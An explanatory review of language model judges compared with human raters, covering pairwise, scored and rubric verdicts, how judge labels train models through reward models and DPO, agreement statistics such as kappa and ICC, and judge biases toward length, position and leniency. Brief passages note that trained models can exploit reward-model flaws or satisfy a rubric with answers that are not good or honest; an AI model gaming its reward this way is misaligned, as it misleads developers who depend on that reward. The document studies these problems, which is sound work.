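# Language model judges compared with human raters: agreement, biases, and their effect on models trained with AI feedback

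## What is a language model judge, and how do its verdicts train other models?

A language model judge is a language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, instructed to score an answer or choose between answers, usually ones written by other language models. Developers use judges because open-ended answers (a travel post, a summary, advice on a lease) have no answer key that a program could check them against, and because human raters, who may be crowd workers, experts or users, are slow and expensive. Developers use the judge's verdicts to rank models and to train them, adjusting a model until it produces more of what the judge rates highly. If the judge errs in the same direction every time, the trained model can pick up that error.

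### Three forms of verdict

The most common judge chooses between two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes the full prompt for such a judge. Under this prompt, the model must "act as an impartial judge", weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not let the answers' order, their length or the assistants' names influence the result. It must then give a short explanation and a final letter, which is A or B for the better answer or C for a tie. The question and the two answers follow these instructions.

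In one of their cases, a shopper buys five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. Assistant A gave the total as $115 and Assistant B as $295. GPT-4, acting as judge, worked out the three subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90) but added them up to $295, called B's answer accurate and chose B. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 reached when the researchers asked it the question without showing it the assistants' answers. They concluded that those answers had misled it.

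A judge can also score one answer by itself, which Zheng and colleagues had it do on a scale from 1 to 10. This takes fewer judgments when there are many models to rank, since ten models make 45 pairs per question but need only ten scores. However, they point out that single scores can miss small differences between two answers and may shift if the judge model changes. The prompt for either method can include a reference solution. They tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 verdicts with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when told to solve the problem first, and in 3 when given a reference solution.

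Judges also differ in how much they write before the verdict. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, includes one judge that names its preferred answer without explanation and another that first writes its own answer to the question.

The third form grades an answer against a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria. The prompt for writing rubrics in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) asks for criteria that belong to the particular question, that an answer either passes or fails, and that avoid vague words such as "good". Other rubrics allow partial credit. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, the judge gives each criterion a whole number from 0 to 4. The method rescales each grade to lie between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average:

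rubric reward = (sum of weight × rescaled grade) ÷ (sum of weights)

Suppose a report earns grades of 4, 2 and 0 on three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The rescaled grades are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the reward is (3 + 1 + 0) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, this reward makes up half of the total, and format, citations and use of the search tool make up the rest. Language models increasingly write the rubric too, producing a new one for each prompt, according to the review of recent work in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026). A judge's biases can then affect both the choice of criteria and the grades.

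### From a verdict to a changed model

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives a clear early account of how a judge's verdicts are used to train a model. It describes training an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. Before the judge is used, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and a second model learns from the rewrites.

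The model in training first produces two answers to the same prompt. The judge then receives the conversation, the two answers as options A and B, and a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen. One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The result is a preference label, a record that one answer won or that the two tied. Instead of recording only the winner, Bai and colleagues took the probabilities that the judge assigned to "A" and "B" and rescaled them to add up to one, so that 0.6 and 0.2 would become a label of 75% for A. These soft labels worked much better in their training than all-or-nothing ones. When they had the judge reason in writing first, its probabilities ran close to 0% or 100%, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without that limit, the trained model learned to give more extreme responses.

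Third, a reward model learns from the labels. A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it gives each answer a single number, r, instead of more text. (A judge of the pairwise kind sees both answers at once; a reward model sees one at a time.) Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard assumption that links the numbers to the labels, the Bradley-Terry model:

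probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them.

Fourth, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. It writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the kinds of answer that scored well. What the algorithm maximises is

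average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant τ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is there because a model that moves too far from its starting point may gain reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal with no separate reward model. Liu and colleagues give the derivation. For the objective above one can write down the best possible model exactly, and turning that formula round expresses the reward of an answer through the model's own probabilities:

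reward = β × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here β is the same constant as τ. The last term is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels out of the gap between their rewards, and the rest goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The gap is log 2 + log 2, or log 4, which corresponds to an 80% chance that the preferred answer wins. If it wins more often than that in the labels, training pushes the two probabilities further apart. DPO trains the model directly on the judge's labels, whereas reinforcement learning first uses them to train a reward model.

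Scores and rubric grades are already numbers, so a developer can use them directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. The judge then grades the model's outputs during training, and the developer does not need a stored set of preference labels.

### Where the human labels stood

This training process predates language model judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps: human annotators rank answers, the developer combines their rankings, a reward model learns from the result, and reinforcement learning tunes the language model against the reward model. Christiano and colleagues introduced the approach in 2017, and OpenAI's InstructGPT made it the standard method for assistants in 2022. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) changes only the source of the labels. In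 the notation of Liu and colleagues, the probability that an AI judge prefers answer 1 replaces the probability that a human rater does.

AI judges seldom replace human raters completely. Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from the AI judge and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from people. Crowd workers then compared the finished models. Human preferences can also shape the judge itself. For the labels with written reasoning, the judge was a model that had already been trained with RLHF to be helpful. Zheng and colleagues expect judges to resemble people because of this kind of training.

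*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, published in 2023, made language model judges a standard way to evaluate models. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. It also reported that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time. The no-explanation judge in *JudgeBench* is based on a bare prompt from AlpacaFarm, another 2023 project. UltraFeedback then provided a large public dataset of AI-generated feedback that anyone could use to train a model. Liu and colleagues describe it as a broader and cheaper source than human comparisons.

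### Judges as the source of reward in 2025 and 2026

Judges supply the reward for tasks that a program cannot check. When a program can check the answer, as it can with a sum or with code that has tests, the reward now often comes from that check instead.

For tasks that are hard to verify, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it replaced the conventional reward model, which requires extensive human labelling, with rubric-guided data and a "generative reward model", a judge that reasons in text before it scores. The same network writes the answers and judges them, and reinforcement learning improves it at both, with what the report calls a minimal set of human annotations. DeepSeek trains specialist models this way, then trains one final model to imitate more than ten of them, so behaviour the judge rewarded can reach the public model indirectly. The company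 calls the scoring highly robust, but its description of the method gives no rate of agreement with human raters. That figure would be especially useful here because the judge shares its weights with the model it grades.

xAI's announcement *Grok 4.1* (2025) states that the company used "frontier agentic reasoning models as reward models" to optimise its model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. These judges evaluate answers at scale without human involvement, but the announcement does not name them or describe their criteria. People later compared the new model with its predecessor in blind tests on live traffic and preferred the new one 64.78% of the time. The announcement also cites an emotional intelligence test scored by another language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

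*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long dialogues. The survey adds that developers often document these practices only partly, so it is uncertain how much commercial models are trained on rewards from judges. Researchers have reason to expect this use of judges to grow, because an experiment cited in *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), Rubrics as Rewards, reported relative gains of up to 31% on a medical test set from training on rubric grades rather than overall ratings. *ImpossibleRubrics* also warns that when the rubric is the reward, the model learns to give any answer that satisfies it, even one that isn't good or honest.

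### Random error, and two meanings of bias

The harm a judge's mistakes do in training depends less on their number than on whether they consistently favour the same kind of answer. Suppose human raters compare 1,000 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer, and prefer the longer one in 500. Two judges each disagree with the raters on 200 pairs, so both have an agreement rate of 80%. The first judge's disagreements are random, with about 100 favouring the longer answer and 100 the shorter, so the longer answer still wins about 500 times. The second judge favours the longer answer in all 200 disagreements, so the longer answer wins 700 times.

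A reward model whose only input was length would learn no preference from the first judge. From the second, it would learn a bonus for length of log(700 ÷ 300), or about 0.85 in the units of the Bradley-Terry formula. The second judge's error is a systematic bias, a departure from human verdicts that runs in one direction and does not average out. More labels would cancel the first judge's random errors more exactly, but would only make the second judge's length bonus more certain. Random error still affects what the reward model learns. If a judge picks the plainly worse of two answers one time in five, the reward model learns too small a gap between them, though it still scores the better answer higher.

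The literature uses "bias" for two different measurements, which are easy to confuse. One is a judge's departure from neutrality on a pair of answers built so that some feature should make no difference to the verdict. To test the effect of order, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave two very similar answers, and showed them to the judge in both orders. To test the effect of length, they took answers that contained a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list before the original, which made the answer longer without adding information. Neither test needs a human rater, because the way the pair is built determines what a neutral verdict would be.

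The other measurement is how far a judge departs from human raters on the same answers. Zheng and colleagues used it to test whether judges favour their own writing, by comparing how often each model won under a given judge with how often it won under human raters. GPT-4's answers won more often when GPT-4 was the judge. The researchers did not call this self-preference, because their data were limited and a controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

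A judge can fail the matched test and still agree with people on average. If both choose the padded list 60% of the time, they share the bias, and a model trained on human labels would have learned it just as well. If people choose the padded list 60% of the time and the judge 50%, the judge is neutral but differs from its human raters. The extra preference for padding is the judge's own only when it exceeds both neutrality and the human rate, for example if it chooses the padded list 80% of the time. Distinguishing these cases requires both matched pairs and human verdicts on them, and many studies have only one of the two.

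Whether human verdicts are a fixed standard for evaluating a judge depends on what the developer wants from annotators, and Coyne distinguishes several possibilities. If annotators are there to apply the developer's own standards to new cases, their disagreements are noise, and a judge that always returns the majority's choice loses no useful information. If they are there as evidence of what a community finds acceptable, a 60 to 40 split is information the developer needs, and the same judge misreports it as 100 to 0.

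## What does it mean that a judge agrees with people 85% of the time?

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on MT-Bench 85% of the time. The 58 raters, mostly graduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. The agreement rate is the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen rater give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Two randomly chosen raters agreed 81% of the time, so GPT-4 appeared to match the experts slightly better than they matched one another.

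Both figures leave out ties. The 85% covers only 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between a GPT-4 verdict and a human vote. When a tie counts as a verdict, GPT-4's agreement with the experts drops to 66%, and the experts' agreement with each other drops to 63% on the first question of each conversation and 67% on the second. Random guessing would agree 33% of the time instead of 50%, because there are three possible verdicts instead of two.

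The 85% excludes GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts as well as human ties. The researchers showed GPT-4 every pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order. Excluding ties favors weaker judges. On votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time without ties and GPT-3.5 agreed 83% of the time, but GPT-4's figure covers 1,944 of about 3,060 votes and GPT-3.5's covers only 1,567. With ties included, agreement is 64% for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-3.5, so the gap grows from 4 percentage points to 10.

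The agreement rate also depends on which pairs of answers are judged. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% when the two models that wrote the answers were about equally good to nearly 100% when one was far better. A test set made up mostly of pairs from unequal models will therefore give a high agreement rate. In training on AI feedback, the judge usually compares two answers that the same model wrote to the same prompt, and these are more likely to resemble the pairs from equally good models.

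### Correcting for chance

Some agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of items the judge gives a particular label multiplied by the share the human rater gives that label, added up over all the labels. If the judge and the human rater each choose A half the time and B half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5. An agreement rate of 85% then gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.70. If both use three labels equally often, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.775.

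Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose people call 90 of 100 answers correct, and a judge calls all 100 correct without reading them. The judge agrees with people 90% of the time, but chance agreement is also 90% (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0), so kappa, the chance-corrected score, is 0.

Kappa can also make a good judge look useless. RewardBench is a test set of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer, and its standard loading code for judges always puts the preferred answer in position A. Every human label is then "A". Observed and chance agreement both equal the share of items on which the judge picks A, so kappa is 0 even for a judge that is right 95% of the time. Shuffling the order of the answers fixes this.

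### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, shuffled the order of the answers on RewardBench. They tested 21 judges from nine developers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 verdicts over 118 runs. They used 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench with expert human verdicts, and 350 items from JudgeBench. JudgeBench's labels record which answer is objectively correct, so agreement with them measures accuracy rather than agreement with human preferences.

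The table gives the judges with the highest and lowest kappa on each benchmark, as Norman and colleagues report them.

| Benchmark | Highest kappa | Agreement | Kappa | Lowest kappa | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.788 | 0.376 |
| JudgeBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.956 | 0.875 | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.656 | 0.271 |
| RewardBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.956 | 0.898 | Qwen 3 8B | 0.829 | 0.616 |

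On MT-Bench, all the judges' kappa scores fall within a range of 0.14, and judges next to each other in the ranking differ by less than 0.01 on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) score 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on *JudgeBench*. Almost two years of progress barely raised the MT-Bench scores, probably because a better model can't agree much more closely with experts who disagree with each other.

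A judge's rank therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B comes 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on *JudgeBench*, a fall of 15 places (the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14). DeepSeek V3.2 falls from 3rd to 13th, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only judge in the top three on all three benchmarks. Some of this movement is noise, because the MT-Bench scores are so close. But the benchmarks also test different abilities, since a judge can have a good sense of what people like and still be unable to solve the mathematics problem it is judging. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the written reasoning of models that normally reason before they answer, which may have lowered those models' scores most on *JudgeBench*.

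### Why an agreement of 0.85 becomes a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues state that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, but their explanation doesn't support that figure. They attribute the whole gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three labels in balanced proportions. Chance agreement of one third gives a kappa of 0.775, as above, and even chance agreement of one half gives 0.70. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 71%, which is far too high for balanced labels. They also claim that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when they lower it.

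A likelier explanation is that the two numbers cover different pairs. The paper's agreement rate leaves out every pair that people called a tie. For kappa, the paper gives only the standard formula, and it lists the labels on MT-Bench as A, B and tie. The paper doesn't explicitly state that kappa includes ties, but if kappa does include them, a gap of this size would be expected.

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of responses and prefer A in 40, prefer B in 40 and call 20 ties. A judge that never calls a tie matches people on 85% of the 80 pairs with a winner, or 68 pairs. It gets all 20 ties wrong, so its agreement over all 100 pairs is 0.68. If it picks A and B equally often, the agreement expected by chance is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.40. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.68 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40), or 0.47.

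Several other numbers fit this explanation:

- **The share of ties.** For the example to give exactly 0.48, people would have to call a tie on just under 19% of pairs. In the data of Zheng and colleagues, 479 of 721 comparisons between two experts' votes contained no tie. That is what one would see if each expert called a tie on just under 19% of pairs, independently of the others.
- **RewardBench.** This benchmark has no ties, and there the chance correction alone nearly suffices. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement of 0.956 predicts a kappa of 0.91, and the paper reports 0.898. The same calculation on MT-Bench predicts 0.70, and the paper reports 0.511.
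- **Krippendorff's alpha.** This measure differs from kappa mainly in that it computes chance agreement from both raters' labels pooled together. It falls below kappa when the judge and the people use the labels in different proportions. On RewardBench the two measures are identical to three decimal places for every judge. On MT-Bench alpha is lower for every judge, by 0.015 for Kimi K2.5, for example. In the worked example it would be lower by 0.014.

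If this is right, chance agreement explains less than half of the drop, and kappa is low mostly because the judge picks a winner where people see a tie. In the example, correcting for chance lowers 0.85 to 0.70, and including ties lowers it further to 0.47. A kappa of 0.48 is also similar to the agreement between human experts. If chance agreement is one third, the 2023 figures with ties included give a kappa of 0.49 for GPT-4 and about 0.45 to 0.5 for two experts compared with each other.

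### Correlation and intraclass correlation

Judges that give scores need different measures, because ordinary kappa counts an 8 from the judge and a 7 from a person as a complete miss, even though the scores are close. The usual choice is Pearson's correlation, r, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 when they follow a rising line exactly and 0 when there is no linear relation. Adding two points to all of the judge's scores, or doubling them, does not change r, so a judge can correlate perfectly with people without ever giving the same score as they do.

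*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built around this weakness. It gives the example of an imaginary judge that scores everything 0.3 too low and so has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. For the benchmark, 54 real judges scored 1,994 answers against reference answers, and three trained annotators also scored each answer at 0, 0.5 or 1. Of the 54 judges, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 or more. The researchers then compared each judge's kappa with the annotators to the annotators' kappa with each other, which averaged 0.801. This left 27 judges that did about as well as a human annotator or slightly better. GPT-4o passed the correlation test at 0.818 but was eliminated in the second step, with a kappa of 0.728.

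The line between passing and failing is not very firm. A judge passed if its kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the human average, and that standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators. Han and colleagues also recomputed the human average for each judge's group, so Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753 while Mixtral 8x7B failed with 0.754.

Surprisingly, Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, had the highest kappa of Han and colleagues' 54 judges, at 0.813. In Norman and colleagues' tests, it came last of 21 on *JudgeBench* and second to last on MT-Bench. The results probably differ because Han and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer to compare with. A model can be good at checking whether two answers match and bad at working out which of two answers is right, so choosing a judge for one task by its ranking on the other would be a serious mistake.

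The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) does fall when a judge is consistently harsh or lenient. Roughly, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, as opposed to differences between the raters or random error. For n answers and k raters, the version that measures agreement for a single rater is

ICC = (MS_answers − MS_error) ÷ (MS_answers + (k − 1) × MS_error + (k ÷ n) × (MS_raters − MS_error))

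MS stands for "mean square", a measure of variation. There is one for variation between answers, one for variation between raters, and one for the remaining variation, called error. Suppose a person scores five answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1. The mean squares are 5 for answers, 2.5 for raters and 0 for error, so the ICC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83.

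Now suppose the answers are closer in quality. The person gives 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and the judge again adds one point to each. The correlation is still 1, but the ICC drops to 0.56. The judge is making the same error as before, and only the spread in quality has changed. This makes an ICC hard to interpret without knowing how much the answers varied in quality.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, that pooled figures can mask weak results on individual benchmarks. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. With all the items pooled, the ICC between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. On MT-Bench alone, it was 0.517, 0.570 and 0.470.

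Despite the low figures on MT-Bench, the models' scores were closer to the human ones there than on STS-B, a benchmark about how similar two sentences are. The average gap was 8.5% of the 0–5 scale on MT-Bench and 10.2% on STS-B, where the ICC was 0.905. Small errors lower the ICC more on MT-Bench, presumably because people gave most of the answers similar scores. For choosing between two good answers, the size of the errors relative to the differences between answers matters more than their size relative to the whole scale.

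The study's main finding, that a 0–5 scale gives the best agreement, is less certain. The pooled advantage over the 0–100 scale is 0.013, and the 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench. The pooled figures also compare the average of six models with the average of twelve people. Averaging cancels out much of the random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that all six models share. Individual judges did worse on the 0–5 scale, ranging from 0.816 for GPT-4o to 0.596 for a small Mistral model.

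### How a high agreement rate can hide a bias

None of these measures shows which kind of answer benefits from the judge's mistakes. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) examined this using a task on which people rarely disagree, marking answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect. Human raters matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so a judge that disagreed with the human verdict was almost certainly wrong. The judges were eleven language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several Llama models, and two simple text-matching programs. They marked answers from nine models, some of which were also judges.

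Llama-3 8B agreed with people more than 80% of the time but scored only 0.59 on Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa. Thakur and colleagues also found that judges with more than 90% agreement could give a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one. A judge that is wrong on 10% of a model's answers can shift its total by at most 10 points, and only if all the mistakes go the same way, so the 90% must be an average over the nine models, with lower agreement on some of them. Such an average can hide the fact that a judge scores one model much more harshly or leniently than the rest.

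The judges' mistakes tended to be lenient. The researchers modelled each judge as giving the right verdict some of the time and guessing otherwise, and when guessing, most judges marked the answer "correct" well over half the time. Leniency also varied with the type of error. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of answers that were too vague, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward" for Edward VI. A model trained on these verdicts could learn that vague answers usually pass.

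Uniform leniency would do much less harm. One of the text-matching programs checked whether the reference answer appeared somewhere in the response. Its scores differed from the human ones, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Likewise, adding a fixed amount to every reward in training changes nothing.

A bias towards one kind of answer is more harmful, and the worked example with ties shows how large it can be. Suppose each of the 100 pairs has a longer and a shorter answer, and people prefer the longer one in 40 pairs, the shorter one in 40, and neither in 20. The judge makes 12 mistakes on the pairs with a winner, all by picking the longer answer, and also picks the longer answer in all 20 ties. The longer answer now wins 72 times out of 100, but the agreement rate is still 85%. Kappa is also still 0.47, because the longer answer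 is as likely to be in place A as in place B.

A reward model trained on these labels would learn a length bonus of log(72 ÷ 28), or 0.94. That is more than the 0.85 it would learn from the biased judge described earlier, which agreed with people only 80% of the time on pairs without ties. The difference comes from the ties, which a judge can label in any way without changing an agreement rate that excludes them.

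This is an extreme case, and real judges also make mistakes in the other direction. But a judge can agree with people often and still have a marked bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on 82.5% of the MT-Bench pairs with a winner and had the second-largest position bias of the 21 judges. Comparing a judge with human raters on the same pairs shows the full size of such a bias only if the comparison includes ties. Without ties, the judge in the example chooses the longer answer 65% of the time instead of 72%.

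## How much do people agree with each other, and where do judges part from them?

If people disagree about which answer is better, no judge can agree with all of them. Suppose every pair of answers splits human raters 80 to 20. Two raters picked at random then agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random rater 80% of the time, which is the highest rate any judge can reach. Its rate is 12 points higher than the human raters' only because it never picks the minority's choice.

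The same arithmetic gives a rough ceiling for MT-Bench, where two experts agreed 81% of the time with ties left out. The best possible score for a judge there lies somewhere between 81% and 89%. The upper end applies if every pair divides the experts equally, about 89 to 11. The lower end applies if the experts are unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly split on the other 38%, where a judge can do no better than a coin flip. GPT-4's 85% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% already fall within that range, so there may be little room left on this test. (The comparison is rough because these rates don't all cover the same pairs.)

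The ceiling also depends on how many people label each item. With the 80 to 20 split, the majority vote of three raters matches the wider majority about 90% of the time, so the same ideal judge that agrees with a single rater 80% of the time agrees with the three-rater vote about 90% of the time.

### Agreement on essays, dialogue and long answers

On the trivia answers described earlier, human raters matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. They agree much less when a task calls for taste or for a grade on a scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured human agreement on six sets of items that several people had graded, comparing each rater with the rounded average of the others. They then tested three fast, low-priced language models from September 2026 (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and Jev, a classifier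 that picks a grade from a fixed list without writing text.

The table gives their results. "Exact" is the share of grades that match exactly, and its judge column shows the best of the three language models. The kappa columns average over all four judges and use a version of kappa that penalises a miss by two levels four times as heavily as a miss by one.

| Items | Rater and other raters, exact | Best judge and people, exact | Rater and other raters, kappa | Judges and people, kappa | Judges and each other, kappa |
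|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 51.4% | 29.8% | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Single chatbot replies | 63.8% | 60.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 64.9% | 56.9% | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Long answers to lay questions | 55.4% | 71.6% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Replies in chats about a topic | 61.7% | 65.6% | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Replies in chats with a persona | 72.6% | 60.6% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

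The judges did worst on the essays, mainly because they graded too low. In the human labels, 36.3% of grades were in the top two of five levels, while no judge put more than 4.2% there. Some of that gap comes from rounding, since nearly half of the essay labels fell halfway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up. But Jev and all three language models also graded lower than people on five of the six other sets with graded scales, counting a set of assistant replies that the table omits. Rao and Callison-Burch tentatively suggest that the human raters followed conventions missing from the text the judges read. That doesn't easily explain how a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, could match 51.0% of the essay grades from the same text, almost as many as a human rater.

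The judges' win on long answers is less impressive than it looks, because no judge was significantly more accurate than a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer. That rule matched 68.1% of the labels.

In every row, the judges agree with each other more than they agree with people. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 84 items on which Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human label. The three language models gave the same wrong grade in 96.0% of their verdicts, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%, so adding judges from other companies does little to cancel out mistakes. However, of the 72 apparent errors on items that several people had graded, 62 were on items that had divided the raters, and there the judges may have settled on an answer that many people would accept.

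### Expert work and peer review

Experts can disagree as much as lay raters. Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, asked three doctoral students with experience in engineering teams whether each of 43 suggested website improvements would be useful. Their kappa was 0.38 when they worked alone and 0.72 after a discussion in which they changed nine labels.

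GPT-5.4, acting as judge, reached a kappa of 0.40 with the experts' majority vote. It was too generous, approving 43% of the suggestions that the experts had rejected. A one-sentence instruction to judge conservatively raised its kappa to 0.48, and GPT-5.5 later reached 0.59. Chowdhury and colleagues divide the last two figures by the experts' 0.72 and conclude that the judges achieve 67% and 82% of human agreement. That is a hard standard, because the experts had debated their answers and the judges had not. Either judge looks better than an expert working alone when compared with the 0.38 from the first round, although a majority vote is easier to match than one person's vote. The sample of 43 items is too small to show which comparison is fairer.

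GPT-5.4's leniency here contrasts with the low grades in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests. A judge can be harsh on essays but lenient on website advice, so a correction tuned on one task could make its grading worse on another. On yes-or-no criteria, the three language models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested matched the human labels for 76% to 79% of verdicts on university chemistry answers and 70% to 80% of verdicts on chatbot replies about health.

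In peer review, language model judges become less accurate as the distinctions they must make become finer. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. The conference had rejected 100 of the papers, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks, its most selective category. The researchers matched the groups by topic, removed the decisions from the files and turned off web search.

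All three models gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but none distinguished papers accepted as posters from those accepted as talks. The median human rating rose from 4.0 for rejected papers to 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for talks. GPT-5.4 and Claude both had medians of 4, 6 and 6 for these groups, and Gemini had 6, 8 and 8. Gemini rated papers in every group higher than people did, while GPT-5.4 and Claude differed significantly from people only on the talks, which they rated lower. The models criticized missing comparisons with other methods more often than people did, and the amount of computing required less often.

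The comparison favours the human reviewers because the conference used their ratings to make its decisions. It also sets the average of several human ratings against a single rating from each model, and an average can express finer differences. Still, a judge used in training usually chooses between two answers from the same model, which is closer to the finer choice.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

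Some disagreement arises because a question has more than one reasonable answer. A rater asked whether a summary is fluent may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks use forced choice, which allows only one answer. A response set instead lets the rater select every answer that seems reasonable.

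Forcing raters to pick one label can make a judge and its human raters look identical when they aren't. Suppose 100 people read a chatbot reply, and 40 call it toxic and 60 call it not toxic. Of the 60, 30% would also have accepted "toxic", so 58 people in all (40 + 18) consider that label reasonable. A judge that rates the reply 100 times also answers "toxic" 40 times, but never selects both labels when allowed to. A developer who removes any reply that at least half the raters could reasonably call toxic would remove this one based on the people's ratings (58%) but keep it based on the judge's (40%).

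The agreement rate can also understate how much a judge and a person agree. Both may find the same two labels reasonable but choose different ones when forced to pick, and this is counted as a disagreement.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They asked the models both to pick one label (a forced choice) and to select every label that could reasonably apply (a response set). The models resolved doubtful cases very differently. When a model rejected the label "fluent" for a summary in the forced choice, the chance that it included "fluent" in its response set ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

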